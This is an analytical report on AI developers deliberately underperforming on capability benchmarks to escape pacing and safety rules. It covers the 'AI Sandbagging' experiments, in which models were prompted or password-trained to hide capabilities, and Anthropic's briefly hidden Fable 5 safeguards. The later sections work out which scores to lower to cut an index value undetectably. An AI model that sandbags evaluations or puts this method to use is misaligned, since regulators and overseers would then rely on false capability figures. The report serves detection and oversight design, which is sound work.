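# Deliberate underperformance by AI developers on capability benchmarks: deterrence and detection

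## Why a developer might want a low score

Deliberate underperformance on capability benchmarks, or developer sandbagging, happens when an AI developer knowingly causes or allows a model's reported capability to be lower than its real capability in order to benefit from the low score. Until recently, developers had little to gain from this. Customers and investors compare models partly by their published scores, so developers are usually tempted to make a model look better than it is. They are tempted to do the opposite when a rule penalizes high scores, for example by delaying a release or reducing the computing power available for research. AI companies have been writing mild rules of this kind for themselves since 2023, and in the second half of 2026 company leaders and forecasters proposed much stricter ones.

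### Benchmarks, indices and who runs the tests

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, a benchmark might have 500 programming problems and score a model by the share it solves. Once the best models solve nearly all the problems, the score no longer separates them, and results on the old test can't be compared directly with results on its harder replacement. A capability index addresses this by combining a model's scores on many benchmarks into a single number.

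The index that comes up most in the pacing debate is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI, a research group, built it from nearly 40 benchmarks to track longer-term trends, according to its *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. The index puts the ability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks on one scale. OpenAI's o3, a model from April 2025, scores about 147, with a 90% confidence interval from 145.3 to 148.5. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point represents roughly 26 days of progress at the frontier. This conversion is useful because several of the proposed rules would delay a developer.

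Either the developer or an outside evaluator can run a benchmark. Epoch AI, for example, runs some evaluations itself and gives frontier models priority. But the developer can test first, and if it uses a model only internally, nobody else can test that model without its permission. The developer also decides how much effort to put into elicitation, the work of getting the best performance out of a model. Prompts, tools, computing budget and further training all affect the score, and a developer can leave some of that work undone.

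### The developer's act and the model's own

In *AI Sandbagging*, van der Weij and colleagues define sandbagging as "strategic underperformance on an evaluation". Their definition covers both the developer of a system and the system itself, either of which might have a motive. In model sandbagging, a model underperforms without its developer intending it, and the developer is among those misled. In developer sandbagging, the developer knows about the underperformance, while regulators, index keepers and the public are misled. This report is about developer sandbagging.

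A developer can, however, use a model's ability to sandbag for its own ends, and the experiments in *AI Sandbagging* come close to testing this. The researchers prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, two leading models of the time, to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities while keeping up their performance on harmless ones. They also trained models further on artificial examples to hide specific capabilities unless the prompt contained a password. The models also hid these capabilities on questions from outside the training data, including WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. Models could also aim for a particular score, which would make sandbagging harder to notice, since a score slightly under a threshold is less suspicious than an obviously competent model failing everything. Getting a model to copy the answers of a weaker model had only "mediocre success".

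So a developer with ordinary tools could lower a score selectively and by roughly the amount it wanted. These results do not show whether this would still work against an evaluator who retrains the model or reads the developer's training records.

### Thresholds that companies already apply

Companies wrote most of the rules now in force for themselves. In a frontier safety policy, a developer names capabilities that would be dangerous and commits to extra safeguards if a model has them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve policies that existed in December 2025, nine of which contain capability thresholds. Under OpenAI's policy, for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI then commits not to release the model until safeguards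 have sufficiently reduced the risk. A higher threshold, "Critical", requires safeguards during development even if OpenAI has no plan to release the model. Nine of the twelve policies set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development.

A result just under such a threshold could therefore save a developer the cost of the safeguards and the delay of building them. All twelve policies contain some commitment on accountability, such as oversight by a board or a third party, but most of the evaluations that determine whether a model has crossed a threshold are the developer's own.

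Seven policies state an intention to elicit a model's full capabilities, so that tests do not underestimate it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Magic and xAI as the only two companies that set thresholds without stating that intention. Their policies also rely most heavily on benchmark numbers, and a numerical threshold is the easiest kind for a developer to stay under by putting less effort into elicitation. This is not evidence that either company has done so. Thresholds in the other policies are largely qualitative, which Microsoft's policy defends as flexibility, and a developer might be able to stay below them by interpreting a middling score generously, without needing a low one.

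Some of these promises now have legal backing. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that covers how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, signatories define measurable risk tiers in terms of model capabilities. In both cases, the developer still sets the thresholds or tiers for its own models.

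### Compute limits tied to measured capability

Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast the most capable AI systems advance. In August 2026, a week after more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing, the forecasting group AI Futures Project described possible domestic rules in *How to pace the US frontier*. Under its central option, a company would have to use at least a set share of its computing power, perhaps 70%, to serve outside customers, and at least another share, perhaps 25%, for safety research whose code and results it publishes. That would leave 5% for making models more capable. The government would measure capabilities with something like the ECI, preferably including some private benchmarks (ones whose tasks developers never see), and would adjust the minimums in response. Auditors would need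 to see evaluations of internal models, and third parties could run some of these evaluations.

Under this plan, a low score could let a developer keep more computing power for capability research. AI Futures Project suggests starting the minimum share for safety at about 5% and raising it later to 25%. With a 70% minimum for customers, that increase would cut the share left for capability research from 25% to 5%. AI Futures Project gives no schedule linking scores to these minimums, but if the increase depended on measured capability, a developer that delayed it by scoring low would have five times as much computing power for capability research until it took effect.

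A developer has less reason to lower its score if the minimums are the same across the industry, and the group describes a compute-based slowdown as applying to all frontier companies equally. Lowering its score would then ease the requirements on its rivals too. If the minimums depended on the industry's best model, a company in second place would gain nothing by looking weaker than it is.

AI companies increasingly use their own models to do AI research, and another option in the same plan is for the government to restrict which models they may use for it. In the preferred version, a company could use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. A low score would not help under this rule, which depends only on the date. In the alternative version, a company could use only models below a certain ECI threshold, so a low score for its best model would let it use that model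 for research immediately.

AI Futures Project expects some gaming. For instance, companies might make their models underperform on tests of AI research ability. It thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the models further on AI research tasks to bring out what they can do, and by having automated auditors review the company's research for signs of training to sandbag. Both ideas are sensible, but the plan includes no trial of either, and both assume auditors would have very deep access. Its designers call the whole plan tentative.

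### Limits on pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist prefers a different yardstick. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued in November that developers should compare models by perplexity or, equivalently, pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next one. Over a text of $N$ tokens the loss is

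$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is $e^L$. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities once log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. If the logarithm is a natural one, that is a perplexity of about 2, as if the model were hesitating on average between two equally likely continuations. Lower loss means a better model, so a developer that wanted to look weak would want this number to be high.

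Pachocki proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning. A developer that reported a falsely high perplexity could continue past the point where its rivals had stopped. The milestone has no date, so the advantage could last a long time.

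No such limit is in force. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, hopes the field will agree to common limits. He has linked the idea to the White House Accords, under which AI companies agreed to establish safety standards (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). But other OpenAI staff soon told critics that the company was not making a specific proposal (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

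It is also not settled who would measure the loss. For now, each company computes its own loss on its own text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that Pachocki named no adjudicator. They think a third party could fairly easily prepare one dataset for all companies. Without a shared dataset, a company could change its measured loss by choosing different test text.

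The choice of tokens also affects the loss. Davidmanheim noted that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose that the sum in the formula comes to 120 for some passage. The loss is 0.8 if the passage is divided into 150 tokens and 1.2 if it is divided into 100, though the model predicts the passage equally well. A developer could therefore move away from a limit by switching to longer tokens. Dividing by characters instead of tokens would prevent this, and OpenAI's staff replied that such adjustments are not hard.

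Larsen and colleagues also imagine a cruder method, in which an extremely capable model never writes the letter Z. The model gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero. Since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, a single Z in the test text makes the loss infinite. They say any auditor would spot this, but they expect subtler versions and see no clear line between gaming and legitimate changes, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once. They still favour the limit as a start because they expect people to notice egregious gaming and improve the standard. Davidmanheim thinks loss is harder to game than most plausible metrics, but grants that a developer set on sabotaging its result on a known dataset could do so fairly easily. They therefore disagree less about the metric than about whether anyone with access to the training data and code will be checking.

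### Index scores and waiting periods

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but listed three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. One is that loss can give false readings. According to a Chinese news report, *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (凤凰网科技, 2026), Kaplan argued that changes to training can worsen the loss figure without weakening the model, so a developer could escape the limit while giving up almost nothing.

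His other two objections concern reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model improves through feedback on its attempts at tasks. Loss does not capture that stage, and models with nearly equal loss can differ by more than 20 index points. Lorica (2026) explains in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that a limit on loss alone would also push companies to do more of this training, despite the alignment problems it brings. A developer that did so could report its loss accurately and still have a far stronger model than the loss suggested.

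According to Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026), Kaplan would keep tracking loss but add three measures: a capability number for the finished model (such as the ECI), tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors embedded in the companies would verify the figures. The capability number would catch gains that loss misses, but it would also bring back the original problem, since a developer that cannot benefit from a bad loss figure could still benefit from a bad benchmark result. Computing power would be harder to misreport by doing badly on a test, but it has become a poor guide to capability. 凤凰网科技 reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, some of them at the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

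Kaplan's measures are meant to work alongside a waiting period that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in November. A company could not use a new model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve later frontier models for a set time, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Amodei also wants mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed third parties. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that such a wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. He generously assumes that the wait applies to every incremental improvement, but the proposal covers only significantly more capable models. A developer whose new model tested as a modest improvement could therefore skip the wait. At the recent pace, the frontier advances between 2 and 3.5 points on the ECI in 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has voluntarily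 adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, but the longer, compulsory wait is still only a proposal.

If the wait depends on how far a new model surpasses the developer's previous one, understating the new model would shorten the wait by making the improvement look smaller. The developer would then have to understate the following model as well, or else show a larger jump than the one it had hidden. Overstating the old model would also make the improvement look smaller, and anyone looking only for suspiciously low scores would miss it.

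### What is known about real cases

None of the examples so far is a confirmed case of a developer lowering a score to escape a rule. Van der Weij and colleagues made models underperform in a research setting, AI Futures Project wrote about what companies might try, and the model that never writes a Z is a thought experiment. These examples show that deliberate underperformance is feasible and that a developer could have a motive for it, but they don't show whether any developer has done it or provide a basis for estimating how often it happens.

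The recent conduct of OpenAI and Anthropic is weak evidence to the contrary. Both published loss figures that companies normally keep secret, and Pachocki acknowledged that doing so gives competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position. But no limit on loss existed at the time, so the companies gave up some secrecy without restricting their own training. The motive to score low has existed longest under the safety policies. A developer that had underperformed there on purpose without being caught would have published an evaluation in which its model fell somewhat short of the threshold, much like the evaluation of a model that really did fall short.

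## Deciding whether a low score counts as deliberate underperformance

A score just under a threshold can come from a weak model, a cheap test or a developer that wanted exactly that result. To tell these apart, an evaluator can break the definition of deliberate underperformance into four conditions. A low score counts only if all of them hold:

1. The model can do better than its reported score.
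2. The developer knows this, or should know it.
3. The developer caused the gap or allowed it to stand.
4. The developer gains from the low score and did not disclose the gap.

### What each condition excludes

The first condition clears a developer whose model is simply weak. It is hard to apply because a model has no single true score. As Marie explains in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (2026), a score on a benchmark where the model works with tools depends on the whole setup, including the surrounding software, the token budget, the time limit and the rules for retries. SWE-agent, a system that lets a model work on code, raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 10.7 percentage points without changing the underlying model. The rule therefore has to specify the conditions under which a model "can" do better.

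The second condition clears a developer whose own model deceived it, or whose model proves stronger when someone later invents a better test. The words "should know" cover a developer that deliberately avoids finding out. They should apply only if the developer had a specific sign that the score was too low and chose not to follow it up, because a broader reading would make every mistake deliberate.

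Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, the document of test results published with the model, reports biology tests on a version without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. On a small fraction of tasks, that version still showed some tendency to consider refusing or underperforming. Anthropic judged that this did not significantly change its conclusions. If the effect had been large and Anthropic had not disclosed it, the resulting low scores would have counted as deliberate underperformance by the developer as well as by the model.

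The third condition excludes gaps that other people create, for example when an outside tester sets the token limit too low. The word "allowed" matters when the developer notices the error and lets the low score stand. Companies have no general duty to correct other people's benchmarks, so staying silent should count as deliberate underperformance only when a rule relies on the score and the developer has submitted or confirmed it.

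The fourth condition concerns gain and disclosure. The gain must come from a rule or decision that rewards the low score itself, so money saved on testing does not count. Disclosure counts only if it reaches the people who rely on the score before they use it, with enough detail for them to correct the score.

### The forms it can take

Deliberate underperformance takes four broad forms, and each resembles something innocent.

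| Form | What the developer does | What it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | Puts less effort into the test than it could | A tight budget or an inexperienced team |
| Weaker version or setting | Submits something less capable than the model the score should describe | An outdated version or a cheap default setting |
| Withheld results or models | Leaves out high scores, or a whole model | An unfinished test or a model still in training |
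| Training to do worse | Trains the model to do badly on tests | Safety training that makes a model refuse some tasks |

*AI Sandbagging* showed experimentally that the last form is possible. It takes deliberate work, so a developer would struggle to explain it away if someone found it. Weak elicitation is much easier to deny because it consists of things the developer did not do.

### Claude Fable 5 and its hidden safeguards

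On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two configurations. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted partners, and Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights but extra safeguards, went to the public. Most of the safeguards were visible to users. If a request touched on hacking or biology, the older, weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user saw a notice.

Anthropic treated requests about building frontier language models differently. According to the original system card, quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, the safeguards for these requests would "not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively than it could.

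Anthropic gave safety as its reason. It worried about speeding up other developers that might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but Anthropic argued that technical limits would also hold back the people most willing to break those terms. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, suggests a competitive motive as well and considers both legitimate. The secrecy may have had a technical purpose. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that a visible block shows attackers which attempts failed, which can help them find a way through.

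*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic. That is a very small share of ordinary use, but a benchmark of AI research ability could consist largely of affected requests. An evaluator who saw a poor answer could not have told whether the cause was the model's lack of ability or the hidden limits.

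Anthropic dropped the hidden part within 48 hours, after heavy criticism from AI researchers. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Goldman. Anthropic kept the safeguard but made it visible. In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 takes over and the user gets a notice. Developers who connect their own software to the model receive a refusal labeled with its category, so a tester can count the blocked tasks.

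During those two days, the first three conditions held. The same weights could do better without the safeguards, and Anthropic knew this because it had built the safeguards. The fourth condition did not hold, because Anthropic wanted rivals to get less help and no rule rewarded it for a low score. Anthropic also described Mythos 5 as the most capable model it had trained, and stated for each evaluation whether the version it tested had safeguards.

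Its disclosure was only partial, however. The launch post listed the visible safeguards but left out the hidden one, which appeared in a 319-page system card. A tester who read that far would have known that the safeguards weakened some answers, but not which ones. If a pacing rule had relied on outside tests of AI research ability, the public model would have scored too low on those tests, and the one paragraph in the system card would not have let the tester correct the result.

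Even when blocks are visible, testers have to decide how to score the blocked questions. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes how Vals AI, an independent testing company, published two sets of scores for Fable 5. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions. When blocked questions counted as failures, it scored 55.56% and fell from second place to 94th. On the company's overall index, the two scoring methods differed by only 0.22 points.

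The article argues that testing the model without safeguards would not settle the matter, because the public cannot use that version. This is a fair point for customers, but a regulator that wants to limit the speed of AI research needs the score without safeguards, because the developer can use the unrestricted version itself. In a related complaint quoted by Goldman, Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI said Anthropic was letting itself use its top model for frontier research while hindering everyone else.

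### Kimi K3.1 Pro and its missing hacking skills

In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. Moonshot had noticed that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws during later training, so it weakened the model itself. Maier (2026) describes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* how the company removed security-related data from two stages of training while keeping general coding tasks.

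Moonshot then measured the effect on its own benchmark, which requires a model to exploit recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. A version trained with the data solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%, so removing the data doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%. The released model still far outperformed its predecessor, which solved 33.3% according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

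Moonshot had reasons to want the lower figure. It did not want to release weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes it. China had also proposed export controls on AI hacking tools the week before. The removal lowered Kimi's score from above to below that of a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% by Moonshot's count. If Moonshot had not disclosed the removal, a score slightly below DeepSeek's would have looked suspiciously convenient.

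But the released model is worse at this task, so the case fails the first condition. It also fails the fourth because Moonshot published both figures. The first conclusion assumes that the ability is gone from the model. If a tester could recover the missing 9.5 points with a little further training, the ability would still be there and 81% would understate it. A rule that applied to everything a company had built, and not only to what it released, should use the stronger version's 90.5%.

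The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested the released model on three new simulated computer networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first open-weight model to reach that level. So the model is still good at hacking, but testing the released version alone cannot confirm how much removing the data reduced its ability. Maier suggests asking other developers for the same comparison with and without the data, which would make such removals easier to judge.

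### A developer that saves money on elicitation

Elicitation is expensive and has no clear stopping point. In Anthropic's chemistry tests, Mythos 5 provided more capability when its users brought more expertise and elicitation to it. A developer that stops early will therefore report less than its model can do. It has caused the gap and probably knows about it. But if it benefits only from the cheaper test, it fails the fourth condition, and the low score is a result of carelessness or frugality rather than deliberate underperformance.

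It is hard to tell why a developer ran a weak test if doing so both saved money and helped it escape a restriction. Comparing the test with the developer's launch results can help separate the two motives. Marie notes that a newly released model may get a long search for good settings, the newest software and the highest reasoning setting for its launch results. Moonshot, for example, ran Kimi at maximum reasoning effort. If a developer did this for customers and then used default settings for a regulator, cost would be a poor excuse, because it had already paid to find the better setup. Cost is a more believable explanation when a developer tests cheaply everywhere.

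### A stronger model kept for internal use

Companies can have good reasons for withholding a model. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, only "strictly limited distribution" from April 2026 because of concerns about its hacking ability. Outsiders knew that this model existed, but if a company keeps a model entirely secret, they have no low score to examine.

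Whether withholding a model counts as underperformance depends on which models the reported score is supposed to cover. A developer that leaves an internal model out of an index of public models has misreported nothing. But if a rule requires a score for the company's best model, leaving that model out has the same effect as sabotaging its test, even if every published score is accurate.

Such a rule must also specify when it begins to apply to a model. A model in training exists as a series of saved versions, and Anthropic tests several of them. Without a fixed date or stage for testing, a developer could keep calling its best model unfinished while its own researchers used it. A requirement triggered only by a large advance can still leave room for judgment. Anthropic's safety policy requires a published risk analysis when a model is "significantly more capable" than those it has already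 publicly analysed, and Anthropic makes that comparison itself.

### Why disclosure is easier to judge than intent

Deliberate underperformance works only if it misleads someone. An index keeper who knows that a score came from a weakened version can ask for another test, adjust the score or leave it out. None of these requires knowing why the developer weakened the model, so the Kimi case is fairly easy to handle, whatever Moonshot's motives may have been.

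Without disclosure, the evaluator has to infer a motive, and scores are poor evidence of motive. Marie gives an example of a gap that could easily be mistaken for deliberate underperformance. Anthropic reported 26.9% for its own Claude Opus 5 on AutomationBench, while Meta, a competitor, reported 50.3% for the same model. Differences in test setup explain these results much better than a plan by Anthropic to make its model look weak. Anthropic's AutomationBench score for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was also far lower than Meta's, at 19.6% against 46.7%, and on another benchmark, OSWorld 2.0, Anthropic reported the higher score for Opus 5, at 75.4% against Meta's 68.3%.

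Motives can also be mixed, as they may have been with Fable 5. In a large company, someone may approve a small testing budget without knowing how the score will be used, while those who do know may never have asked for a low score. Proof of intent would usually have to come from the company's records or employees.

### A rule that asks only about effort

A regulator could avoid the question of intent by asking only whether the developer made a reasonable effort to bring out the model's abilities. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose something similar in *Declare and Justify*. Developers would have to list the assumptions behind their evaluations, including that elicitation was adequate, and justify them to outside experts. Development would stop if the tests revealed unacceptable danger or the justification was not good enough. Barnett and Thiergart are mainly concerned with tests that miss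 real dangers, but the same requirement would make deliberately weak testing harder to defend.

Such a rule is useful because a reviewer can check effort. The burden falls on the developer, which has the relevant information and can show which version it tested, with what tools and budget, and how many attempts it allowed. The rule also covers developers that test too little to save money or to avoid finding out what the model can do. That seems right, since a regulator relying on a score that is too low will make the same mistake whatever the reason for the low score.

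"Reasonable" is hard to define. For misuse by outsiders, Barnett and Thiergart suggest a workable standard: evaluators should have more than the public gets, such as versions without safety training and the ability to train the model further. For harm that a model might cause on its own, evaluators would need to get close to the limit of its abilities, and Barnett and Thiergart think it is unclear how anyone could currently justify claiming to have done so. Read strictly, their rule might therefore halt much frontier development, which goes far beyond policing how carefully companies test. A pacing rule could instead require less, that the developer test the model with at least the setup its own researchers use.

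Under a fixed minimum, a developer could complete the required steps and stop, even if it knew a better method. The requirement would also burden small companies more than large ones, and it would not by itself catch a developer that trained its model to do badly and then tested it carefully.

These objections matter most if falling short brings a penalty, and less if the regulator just rejects the score and treats the model as more capable until someone repeats the test properly. An honest developer would then lose some time, and a dishonest one would gain little from a careless test. The regulator could reserve fines and accusations of deception for cases with evidence of intent, where laws against false statements may also apply.

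## How far a lowered score moves an index

The damage a weak test does depends on how far the low score moves the number that a rule relies on. In a plain average of 40 benchmarks, losing 10 points on any one test would lower the average by a quarter of a point. In the ECI, which is not an average, the same loss can have a noticeable effect or almost none, depending on the benchmark. A developer can calculate this effect in advance.

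### From benchmark scores to an index value

The ECI uses item response theory, which comes from educational testing and makes it possible to compare students who took different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a model's expected score on a benchmark as

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}},$$

where $C$ is the model's capability (its ECI value), $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $a$ is the benchmark's slope. A model should score 50% when its capability equals the difficulty, and more than that when its capability is higher. The slope sets how quickly the expected score rises around that point. For example, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model that improves from an ECI of 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

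A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the scores in the dataset. Epoch AI then rescales the results, fixing GPT-5 at 150 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130. The calculation does not use release dates or computing power. Because it covers all models at once, new data on some models can slightly change the values of others.

The dataset is missing many scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or about seven scores per model. A developer that can influence a handful of scores may therefore influence most of the index's data on its model.

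Their version used least squares, choosing the values that minimized the squared gaps between actual and expected scores. On 4 November 2026 Epoch AI moved to a Bayesian model. Álvarez and Barry (2026) say in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that this gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. The new version produces a distribution of plausible values for each model's capability. The published ECI is the mean of that distribution, and the 90% interval runs from its 5th to its 95th percentile.

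The new version also estimates how noisy each benchmark is, so an erratic benchmark counts for less. It assumes that scores scatter around the expected score $p$ with

$$\text{standard deviation} = 2\sigma_b\sqrt{p(1-p)},$$

where $\sigma_b$ is the benchmark's noise level. The scatter is widest at an expected score of 50% and shrinks towards 0% and 100%. This detail changes which scores a developer would want to lower.

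### Why there is no fixed list of weights

The effective weight of a benchmark is how far the index moves when the score on that benchmark changes by a given amount. Epoch AI has no fixed list of weights to publish, because the same benchmark can matter a great deal for one model and very little for another. Under the formula, a small gain in capability raises the expected score at the rate

$$s = a\,p(1-p).$$

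A steeper slope makes $s$ larger, and so does a score near the middle of the range. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at a score of 50%, 0.09 at 90% and about 0.01 at 99%. A nearly solved benchmark therefore provides little information about how strong a model is.

*A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a simplified version of the ECI. In that version, a score of 50% on the private research-level mathematics problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier places a model at 161.6, give or take 0.75 points. A score of 95% places it at 176, give or take 4.

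Suppose that a developer lowers some scores while the difficulties and slopes stay fixed. Under least squares, the model's capability then changes by approximately

$$\Delta C \approx \frac{\sum s\,\Delta p}{\sum s^2},$$

where $\Delta p$ is the change in each score and both sums run over all the benchmarks the model took.

Suppose a model has honest scores of 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% on five benchmarks, all with a slope of 1. These scores fit the formula exactly. The fourth column of the table shows how far $C$ moves if the developer lowers each score on its own by 10 percentage points.

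| Benchmark | Honest score | $s$ | Change in $C$ | Score of a model weaker by 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 90% | 0.09 | −0.05 | 84% |
| Easy | 70% | 0.21 | −0.13 | 58% |
| Middle | 50% | 0.25 | −0.15 | 38% |
| Hard | 30% | 0.21 | −0.13 | 20% |
| Hardest | 10% | 0.09 | −0.05 | 6% |

Lowering the score on the middle benchmark reduces $C$ almost three times as much as lowering the score on the easiest one. Lowering all five scores by 10 points each reduces $C$ by 0.51.

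A slope of 1 keeps the arithmetic simple, but slopes on the ECI scale are much shallower. If all five benchmarks had a slope of 0.1, roughly the same as WeirdML's, the changes would be ten times as large. The developer would lose 1.5 ECI points by lowering the middle score, 0.5 by lowering the easiest and 5.1 by lowering all five scores.

Adding benchmarks to an index reduces the effect of a drop on any one of them. With 20 benchmarks spread over the same range, a 10-point drop on one in the middle would lower a model's ECI score by about 0.4 points instead of 1.5. A 10-point drop on all 20 would still lower it by 5.1 points, so a larger index is no better protected against a developer that lowers its score on every benchmark.

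A narrower index is easier to move. Epoch AI also publishes separate values for mathematics, software engineering and hacking. It calculates a domain's value for any model with as few as two scores between 5% and 95% in that domain. A rule about hacking that relied on the hacking value could therefore depend on just two tests.

### What the Bayesian version changes

The Bayesian version weights the same five scores more evenly. It assumes less noise near the ends of the range, so falling 10 points short of an expected 90% counts for more than before. With a noise level of 0.1 on every benchmark, a typical value in Epoch AI's starting assumptions, lowering the middle score by 10 points lowers $C$ by about 0.11, compared with about 0.09 for the same drop on the easiest benchmark.

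Scores of exactly zero have an outsized effect. The index treats 0% as 0.1% because its noise formula cannot handle a true zero. Cutting the hardest benchmark from 10% to 0% lowers $C$ by about 0.36 in this example, compared with 0.05 under least squares. The new version depends roughly on the odds of success, which fall from 1:9 to 1:999.

A similar problem occurs at the top of the range, where the index treats 100% as 99.9%. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) shows that this choice affects the results. A developer could exploit it by having its model miss a question or two on a test where it would otherwise get a perfect score. The drop would look trivial in percentage terms but could lower the model's index score more than a much bigger drop elsewhere.

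Both sets of figures assume that the benchmarks' difficulties stay fixed, but the real index estimates those difficulties from the same scores. If few models have taken a new benchmark and a leading developer scores low on it, the index will overestimate the benchmark's difficulty. This reduces the effect on the developer's own index value and makes rivals who did well on the benchmark look stronger.

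### Lowering one score or all of them

Lowering one score shows up in the residual, which is the difference between a model's score on a benchmark and the score its index value predicts. If the developer in the example lowers the middle score from 50% to 40%, $C$ falls by 0.15 and the formula now predicts about 46%, so the residual is −6 points. Lowering the easiest score by ten points barely lowers the index but leaves a larger residual, of more than nine points.

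Large targeted drops are even more conspicuous. To move $C$ by 0.51 through the middle benchmark alone, the developer would have to cut that score from 50% to about 15%, well below the 38% predicted from its new index value.

Lowering all five scores by 10 points still leaves some residuals, though much smaller ones. For instance, the score on the hardest benchmark falls to 0%, while a model weaker by 0.51 would get 6%. The developer can reduce every residual to zero by copying the last column of the table, which lowers the scores by 6, 12, 12, 10 and 4 points.

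An honest but weaker model would get exactly these scores, so nobody could detect the deception by comparing the scores with one another. Detecting it would take other information, such as a new test or the company's records. The developer does not need to imitate a weaker model's individual answers, which van der Weij and colleagues found hard, because the index uses only the total for each benchmark.

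An overall drop can also be easy to arrange. Many models can spend more or less time reasoning before they answer, and an earlier version of the index listed these settings separately. In Epoch AI's data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 142.5 with up to 32,000 tokens of reasoning and 138.1 with none, so someone who turned reasoning off would have hidden 4.4 points.

The lowered scores were closer to those of a comparable model on some benchmarks than on others. Without the extra reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 5% of the problems in the first three tiers of FrontierMath, while xAI's Grok 3, which had the same index value, solved 4%. On OTIS Mock AIME, a set of problems in the style of a school mathematics competition, they solved 36% and 56%. A model run at a weaker setting will not always score exactly like a weaker model, but honestly tested models also differ from one another by this much.

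Honest developers also specialize. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks rank models identically. Benchmark scores are correlated well enough for one very low score to stand out, but any statistical test on residuals has to allow for considerable variation among honest developers.

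### What hidden points are worth in time

At the recent pace of 14 points a year, hiding 3 points hides about 2.6 months of progress.

Small drops in score would be enough for the developer. In the five-benchmark example with slopes of 0.1, a model that really was 3 ECI points weaker would score only about 3, 7, 7, 6 and 2 percentage points lower. The choice of software around a model can change a score by more than that.

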